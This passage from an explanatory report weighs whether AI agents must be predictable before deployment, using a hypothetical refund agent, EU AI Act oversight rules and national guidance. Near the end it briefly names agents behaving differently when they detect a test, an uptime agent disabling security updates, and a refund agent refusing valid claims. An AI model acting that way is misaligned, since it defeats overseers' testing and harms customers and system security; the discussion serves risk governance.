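Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. They also want the requirements to rise with the agent's autonomy. An inconsistent coding assistant is merely annoying because developers review its suggestions, and they think this is why such assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. They call reliability "a hard prerequisite for deployment" when the agent's output is the final action.

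The shop could apply this in stages. At first the agent only proposes refunds, and a clerk approves each one. If its proposals meet the required standard, it may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, and after several months within its error budget, refunds of up to $200. If it exceeds its error budget, it goes back a stage.

The lower standard relies on human review to make up for an unreliable agent, but a tired reviewer misses dangerous actions, as in Turan's simulation. If the reviewer approves almost everything, the agent is autonomous in practice, whatever its official stage. The shop should therefore apply the lower standard only if its clerks reliably catch errors that it has planted among the agent's proposals.

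### Legal requirements and official guidance

Two articles of the EU's AI Act come close to requiring predictability, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One of them, Article 14, requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* specifies that they must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect "unexpected performance", override its output and stop it safely. The oversight must also suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. This resembles Rabanser and colleagues' second proposal, except that the law ties the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy rather than its reliability.

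Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", but the text in the European Commission's *Article 15* gives no minimum figure. Here, "consistently" seems to mean something other than agreement between runs. Agent B, which is right on a random 90% of invoices, could keep the same accuracy for years and so arguably perform consistently in the Act's sense.

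Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

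In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature (quoted in TinyFish, *Five Eyes to Enterprises*).

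The agencies therefore ask organisations to use agents where unpredictable behaviour can do little harm, instead of asking them to wait until agents are predictable. On a strict reading, this would rule out the refund agent, because it pays out money and reads customers' records.

Singapore takes a more permissive approach in the framework for companies it launched in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Under the framework, companies should test agents for accuracy, robustness and compliance with policy, then deploy them gradually and keep monitoring them (Mayer Brown, 2026). They should also test the agent's entire workflow and limit the first release to certain users or features (Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). The shop's staged plan would fit this advice.

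### Is predictability a prerequisite?

The main argument for requiring predictability before deployment is that without it an overseer has to check every case or choose which ones to check at random. Another is that the customers who suffer the early failures never agreed to take part in an experiment. Agents also become harder to withdraw over time. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a procurement agent has excessive permissions, other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker later exploits the procurement agent.

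A requirement would also give developers a reason to work on the problem. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety have improved more than consistency because developers have been training for the first two.

One objection to the 95% requirement is that the shop's own clerks might not meet it. If five clerks each decide 97% of refunds correctly and make their mistakes independently, all five will be right on only 86% of requests. The shop should give the same 400 requests to its clerks before setting the figure, since rejecting an agent that is steadier than they are would leave customers worse off. The comparison is less helpful for severe failures, because a fault in the agent can affect all 10,000 requests a month, while a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's cases.

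If companies had to prove in advance that an agent was completely predictable, they could never deploy anything. The six agencies write that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess risks fully before deployment, and Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour may not reveal what an agent will do in new conditions. Companies can learn how an agent behaves by deploying it on a small scale, but this provides evidence only about common failures. At 1,000 requests a month, the shop would need two and a half years to collect 30,000 runs, so protection against severe violations has to be in place from the first day.

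Developers can also game the scores. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for them without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. An agent that refuses every refund gets the same result every time, and a developer could tune an agent to a fixed set of test requests. The shop can prevent both by scoring whether decisions are correct and by using new requests for each test. It is less protected against an agent that behaves differently when it detects a test, though a much higher departure rate in live use than in testing would be a warning sign.

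Finally, a predictable agent may pursue the wrong aim. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. It could do so every time. Similarly, a refund agent told to keep costs down might always refuse valid claims from customers who rarely complain. The shop's tests would reveal this only if they included enough such customers. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability is necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

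Not every agent needs to be predictable before it is deployed. An agent that only drafts replies for a clerk can be erratic and still save time, provided the clerk carefully checks each draft. Full automation doesn't always require predictability either. If a shop can afford 100 wrong $20 refunds a month, it can let an agent issue small refunds on its own and measure the agent's consistency during use.

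Predictability requirements should apply to particular permissions rather than to deployment as a whole. Some actions won't be checked in time, and the company could neither reverse nor tolerate their worst outcome. Before allowing an agent to take such an action, the company should have either evidence that this outcome is rare enough under the conditions of use or a hard limit that prevents it. Without either, the agent should not have that permission, however high its average success rate. The shop could therefore let its agent pay $20 refunds after modest testing, but should not give it a tool that can open every customer's records.
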